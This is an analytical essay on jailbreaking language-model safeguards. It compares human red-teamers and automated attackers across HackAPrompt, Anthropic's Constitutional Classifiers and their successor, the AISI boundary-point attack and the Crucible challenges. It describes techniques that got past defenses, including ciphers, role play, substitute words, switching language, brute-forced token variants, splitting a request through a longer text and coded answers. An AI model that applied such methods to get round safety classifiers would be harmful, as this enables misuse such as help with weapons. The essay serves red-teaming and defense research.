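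But a program that grades messages by how close they come to getting a harmful answer would give the harmless question the lowest possible grade, whatever the model replied, and would then discard the most informative message of the search. To use such questions, a program has to keep the reply and have some way to work out what caused it.

Automated attackers can also learn from the results of their attempts. PAIR's attacking model reads the target's replies, and AutoRISE's coding agent guesses why its score changed and records what it learned. A person who ignores the replies and keeps regenerating answers learns no more from a refusal than a program that receives only a pass-or-fail score.

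### Do people succeed by reasoning about the defense?

The winning HackAPrompt team's work on level 9 shows why it is hard to say how human jailbreakers search, iterate and reason. The level put a slash before every character a participant typed, so the model could no longer read English words. The team reasoned, sensibly, that a language in which one character can carry a whole meaning would survive the slashes better. They tried several languages and found that Chinese worked best, which supported their theory.

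Their next theory was less convincing. The model kept criticizing the input, and the team decided that it had learned from its training data to treat text broken up by slashes as bad grammar. But the model was probably just following the level's template, which told it to write a paragraph about why the input, "separated by slashes", was a bad idea. Still, the theory led the team to write dozens of scenarios in which slashes would be a reasonable choice, and one of these became part of their first solution. A mistaken explanation can therefore help a search by leading people to try something different, much as a random restart does.

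At other times brute force worked better than reasoning. The second team saw that rivals had solved two levels with seven tokens. They knew which languages the model had mainly been trained on, so they tried translations of the phrase, but none of their 2,500 prompts worked. One member then wrote a program to generate all the six- and seven-token variations on the phrase with changed capitals or missing letters. This solved one of the levels, and rerunning old prompts solved the other. However, their later brute-force attempts mostly failed. The competition also suited brute force unusually well, because the goal was a short, fixed phrase that a program could check exactly.

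Selection makes human reasoning look better than it is. If 2,800 equally skilled people each made ten attempts, with a 7.7% chance of success per attempt, they would average less than one success each, but luck alone would probably give somebody five or more. That person could then write a persuasive account of their method. Such luck can't explain the leading HackAPrompt teams, who did well on level after level for weeks, but it could explain much of what people believe about individual tricks. Inie and colleagues also chose participants for their prominence, which people probably gain by posting successes. One participant couldn't recall an attack that had failed in the end.

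Red-teamers in Li and colleagues' survey disagreed about what worked against the same defenses, which suggests that they weren't all reading those defenses accurately. One person found fiction reliable against LAT, while another found LAT more resistant to fiction than other models. Plain requests worked extremely well on CYGNET for one person, while others had to work hard for every answer. Both accounts of a defense could be true, since the requests and the people differed, but then each explained at most part of the defense.

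Expertise seems to help. Inie and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues' study of 92 people with different backgrounds. People without special training could jailbreak models, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. They may have reasoned better or just known more tricks.

Nasr and colleagues' automated search gained 19 percentage points against MELON once it had the defense's paper and code. This is the best measurement of how much understanding a defense helps an attacker. People who attack an unfamiliar defense have to work out its design themselves, so they would presumably gain less.

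To study this in people, researchers would have to vary what red-teamers can see. Half of the red-teamers could read the model's full replies while the other half got only a grade for each message, with the same number of messages for everyone. Red-teamers could also write down why they thought an attempt had failed before sending the next one, and the researchers could test those explanations afterward. Li and colleagues published red-teamers' notes on their successful jailbreaks, including other ideas they had tried. But the dataset leaves out failed conversations, so nobody can tell from it how often red-teamers had a confident theory about a defense but failed to break it.

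## Are there defenses that resist people and then fall to machines?

If defenses fail because developers fit them to particular tests, then a defense that developers hardened against people should sometimes have weaknesses that people rarely find but a program could. The most heavily tested candidate is Constitutional Classifiers, a set of classifier safeguards that Anthropic built for its Claude models. People have attacked several versions for thousands of hours, and in February 2026 researchers reported that a program had broken one. But people had also broken some versions by then, so this only partly reverses the usual result.

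### Training data from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed the defense in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop laypeople from getting a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They reason that a layperson would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and couldn't check any of them, so getting one answer would be of little use. The defense therefore targets *universal jailbreaks*, approaches that each work on nearly all the questions in a field.

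The training data starts from a *constitution*, a list in plain English of what the model may and may not discuss. The example constitution for chemical weapons allows high-school chemistry and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions for every allowed and forbidden category, then answers them. Other programs remove accidental refusals, translate and paraphrase the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.

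Anthropic also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and had it write new attacks, including some that take several messages. Anthropic trained the classifiers on these attacks, along with a lot of harmless text. Because the classifiers were never fitted to human attackers alone, they are an imperfect test of whether defenses that resist people then fall to machines.

One classifier reads the user's message and another reads the model's answer. After every token $y_t$, the second one estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. It cuts the answer off as soon as any estimate passes a threshold $\tau$:

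$$\max_{t}\ p(\text{harmful}\mid y_1,\dots,y_t)>\tau$$

On a sample of prompts from human red-teamers, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even against a model with no safety training, they succeeded only 16% of the time. Sharma and colleagues think this rate was low because red-teamers had changed the questions so much to get them past the classifiers that the answers were no longer very harmful.

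### A private bounty and a public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype with a bounty program. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated over two months. They were given ten forbidden questions and a description of the system, and could win up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

A grading model compared each answer with a rubric, a list of key points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as a typical unguarded answer. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers needed full detail to pass, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

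Many of the better reports succeeded more by exploiting the grader than by getting past the classifiers. Some participants got answers so long that they matched the rubric by volume. Others reworded a question until it seemed harmless and got an answer that overlapped with the rubric but, in the researchers' view, was much less useful.

Sharma and colleagues estimate the practical benefit by assuming that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the process has ten steps and each needs a detailed answer, the attacker gets all ten only $0.6^{10}\approx 0.6\%$ of the time. But this calculation treats the steps as independent, and a universal jailbreak would make them succeed together.

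The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for practical use. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

People did better than that figure suggests when Anthropic opened a public demonstration in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. Successful attackers used ciphers, role play and harmless substitutes for harmful words, which red-teamers had also used on other defenses.

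The demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants could have each answer graded immediately, while a criminal would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally patch them.

### What changed in Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trace two weaknesses to the first design's separate classification of questions and answers. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through a longer text, so that the whole request never appeared in one place for the input classifier to detect. An attacker could also have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the question.

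These tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, but scored 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the difference between the two attack scores because it suggests that attackers could find versions that harm the answers less.

Their remedy is an *exchange classifier*, which reads the question and answer together while the model is still writing. It cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, so they put a cheap classifier in front and sent only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. The cheap classifier refuses nothing by itself, so many false alarms are acceptable at that stage.

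In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the protected model's own internal states. The model computes these states anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For suspicious exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, which makes the combination harder to fool than either one alone.

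Training the probe raised a problem that any filter for unfinished answers has. Suppose that two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. The labels apply to complete answers, so an ordinary loss would teach the probe to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position $t$ by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/T}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s/T}}$$

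where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last few tokens and $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions with high harm scores dominate the loss. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm is very costly.

### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

The red-teaming used the same format as the earlier bounty, but with eight questions instead of ten. An answer again passed if it scored at least half as high on the rubric as an answer produced without safeguards. An attack that passed on more than five of the eight questions counted as a *high-risk vulnerability*. Red-teamers put different amounts of effort into the four systems, so Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries.

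| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

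The final system looks almost four times as hard to break as the first and costs far less, but the comparison rests on very few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions before the last two tests, and gave participants sample questions with rubrics.

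The hours are also hard to compare. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to develop. Four attacks on the first system passed on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to develop. Only one attack on the exchange classifier passed on all eight, and it took 100 hours. These development times are self-reported.

Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak of the final system. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system without the probe, with a lot of work and the help of automated tools. They also warn developers that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead to overfitting, and recommend regular red-teaming by people.

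### How much longer experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading developers' safeguards since about 2023 and records how long its experts take to break them. In December 2025, AISI reported that finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. It still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

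In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies puts the two times at about 10 minutes and more than seven hours. The team used a public attack it already knew on the first model, so the 10 minutes measure how long it took to apply that attack, while the seven hours presumably include finding one that worked. A developer could have caused much of that increase just by blocking every public attack. Davies calls time a rough metric.

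The increase also applies only to what developers have chosen to protect. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers, and much less to models becoming more capable. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models with higher exam scores resisted attacks only slightly better. This doesn't fit well with Panfilov and colleagues' expectation that human red-teaming will become less effective as models grow more capable.

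### The automated result of February 2026

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026) reported that a fully automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against the version of Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025.

They measured success with rubric scores on biology questions not used to develop the attack. The average score of the non-empty answers rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic follow-up prompting. Taking the best of 50 tries per question raised these scores to 39.9% and 80.4%. Against the input classifier guarding OpenAI's GPT-5, the average rose from 0% to 75.6%.

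Developing the attack on Claude took 660,000 queries and triggered the classifiers many times. The researchers used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, but an ordinary user would probably have lost access long before the attack was ready. So the result applies only to the classifiers, not to a company's other defenses, such as account bans. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many requests, and reports that both companies have developed countermeasures to this attack.

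Anthropic began trying out the version with the probe on December 1, four days after the date Davies and colleagues give for their target. The attack therefore most likely targeted an earlier version, so its success isn't directly comparable to the single vulnerability that people found in the newer one.

### Did hardening against people leave a gap for programs?

The automated result fits the prediction in one respect, since the paper's published example of an attack, made against a much simpler classifier, reads as gibberish that nobody would type. A defense can evidently withstand most human attackers and still be vulnerable to inputs unlike anything they would try.

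It is much harder to show that testing with people caused the weakness. Automated attacks have also broken GPT-5's input classifier, image classifiers, academic defenses for language models and, in *Claudini*, an open OpenAI safeguard. Learned classifiers may generally have such weaknesses, however they were tested.

The query counts even suggest that hardening against people helped against the program. Davies and colleagues needed only 25,000 to 30,000 queries to get past a simple classifier, a small OpenAI model given a written instruction, but more than 20 times as many to get past Constitutional Classifiers. If Anthropic's work had protected only against human styles of attack, the two should have taken about the same number of queries. The comparison is rough, because the attack on the simple classifier had to get only one short question past it.

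People had already had some success against the defenses that the program beat. Bounty hunters had found universal jailbreaks of the older designs. On the system with separate classifiers, they found about one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 queries, so there's no sign that the program needed fewer queries than a crowd. Its clearest advantage was price. The queries cost about $330, whereas Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four people who beat the public challenge. But the $330 doesn't include months of research, and AISI also says that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help.

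None of these tests cleanly separated people from programs. The automated attack dealt only with the classifiers, and the researchers overcame Claude's own refusals with a jailbreak that a person had found. The red-teamers who tested the final system sent about 114 queries an hour, so some of them were probably using scripts. Sharma and colleagues also mention that some of their participants used other language models to help develop attacks.

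The success criteria differ too. Anthropic counted attacks that passed on more than five questions or on all of them, while Davies and colleagues averaged scores and left out empty answers. An average of 68% could mean fairly good answers to every question or excellent answers to two thirds of them. The best link between the two measures is Anthropic's confirmation that the attack would have met the bar for a universal jailbreak in its bounty program. The evidence still covers only one automated method and two companies' defenses, which is too little to show how often automated attacks beat defenses that resist people.

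### Automated and manual attacks on 30 challenges

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader comparison. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a website run by the security company Dreadnode where people practice attacking AI systems. In most challenges, the attacker had to extract a secret from a model or make it misuse a tool. Users could either type into a chat window or send messages from their own programs.

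Mulla and colleagues used simple rules, then a trained classifier and finally language models to decide which sessions were automated. For each pair of user and challenge, they checked whether the user ever solved the challenge. Pairs with any automation succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for purely manual ones. Users who only automated solved 76.9%, and those who mixed automated and manual work solved 63.1%.

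The paper concludes that automation does best on challenges that require systematic exploration, and that manual attacks sometimes do better on those that require creative reasoning. Its results for individual challenges support this only weakly.

| Challenge | What the attacker faced | Users | Manual success | Automated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turtle | A model that can run system commands | 87 | 8% | 75% |
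| popcorn | A database behind a model, with extra controls | 26 | 0% | 50% |
| librarian | A database behind a model | 82 | 41% | 25% |
| extractor | Protected information | 831 | 33% | 27% |
| whatistheflag | A secret in the model's instructions | 394 | 71% | 100% |
| brig1 | An agent with outside tools | 311 | 4% | 6% |

Popcorn and librarian are very similar challenges, but automation did better on one and worse on the other. The paper's example of human creativity, in which somebody got the secret on the twelfth try by asking for a riddle, comes from whatistheflag, where every user who automated succeeded. Many of the automated rates also depend on a handful of people. Only about four users automated on turtle, and about four on librarian. (The paper says that manual solutions usually came faster, too, but its timings conflict. It gives a manual solving time for popcorn, which nobody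 solved manually according to its own table.)

The 22-point lead of users who automated doesn't come from their choice of challenges. Mulla and colleagues warn that people are more likely to automate when a challenge is hard, which could distort the overall comparison. But if the users who automated had succeeded at the manual rate on each challenge they tried, they would have solved about 48% of them, almost exactly the manual average.

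The difference could still come from who the attackers were. People who can write an attack script probably know more about security than the average visitor, and they had to care enough about a challenge to write one. The sorting method adds to the difference. Sessions with ten or fewer requests were initially labeled "manual" and those with more than 1,000 "automated", so casual visitors who tried a few messages and left count as manual. People who solved a challenge in a few messages also count as manual, which reduces the difference.

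Automated sessions also made far more attempts, averaging 472.5 against 8.0 in manual ones. In one session on popcorn, a user's program failed 613 times with variations on a few ideas, then succeeded on the next attempt. A person working manually would almost certainly have given up, but a person had chosen the program's approach, so "automated" here often means that software repeated and varied a human idea.

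Most of the targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, models from 2023 that were instructed to keep a secret and sometimes had a few extra controls. The comparison is decent evidence that a script helps an attacker who already has an idea. But because people beat many of these targets easily, it provides little evidence about defenses that have withstood people. On brig1, which only 4% of manual attackers solved, automation barely helped.
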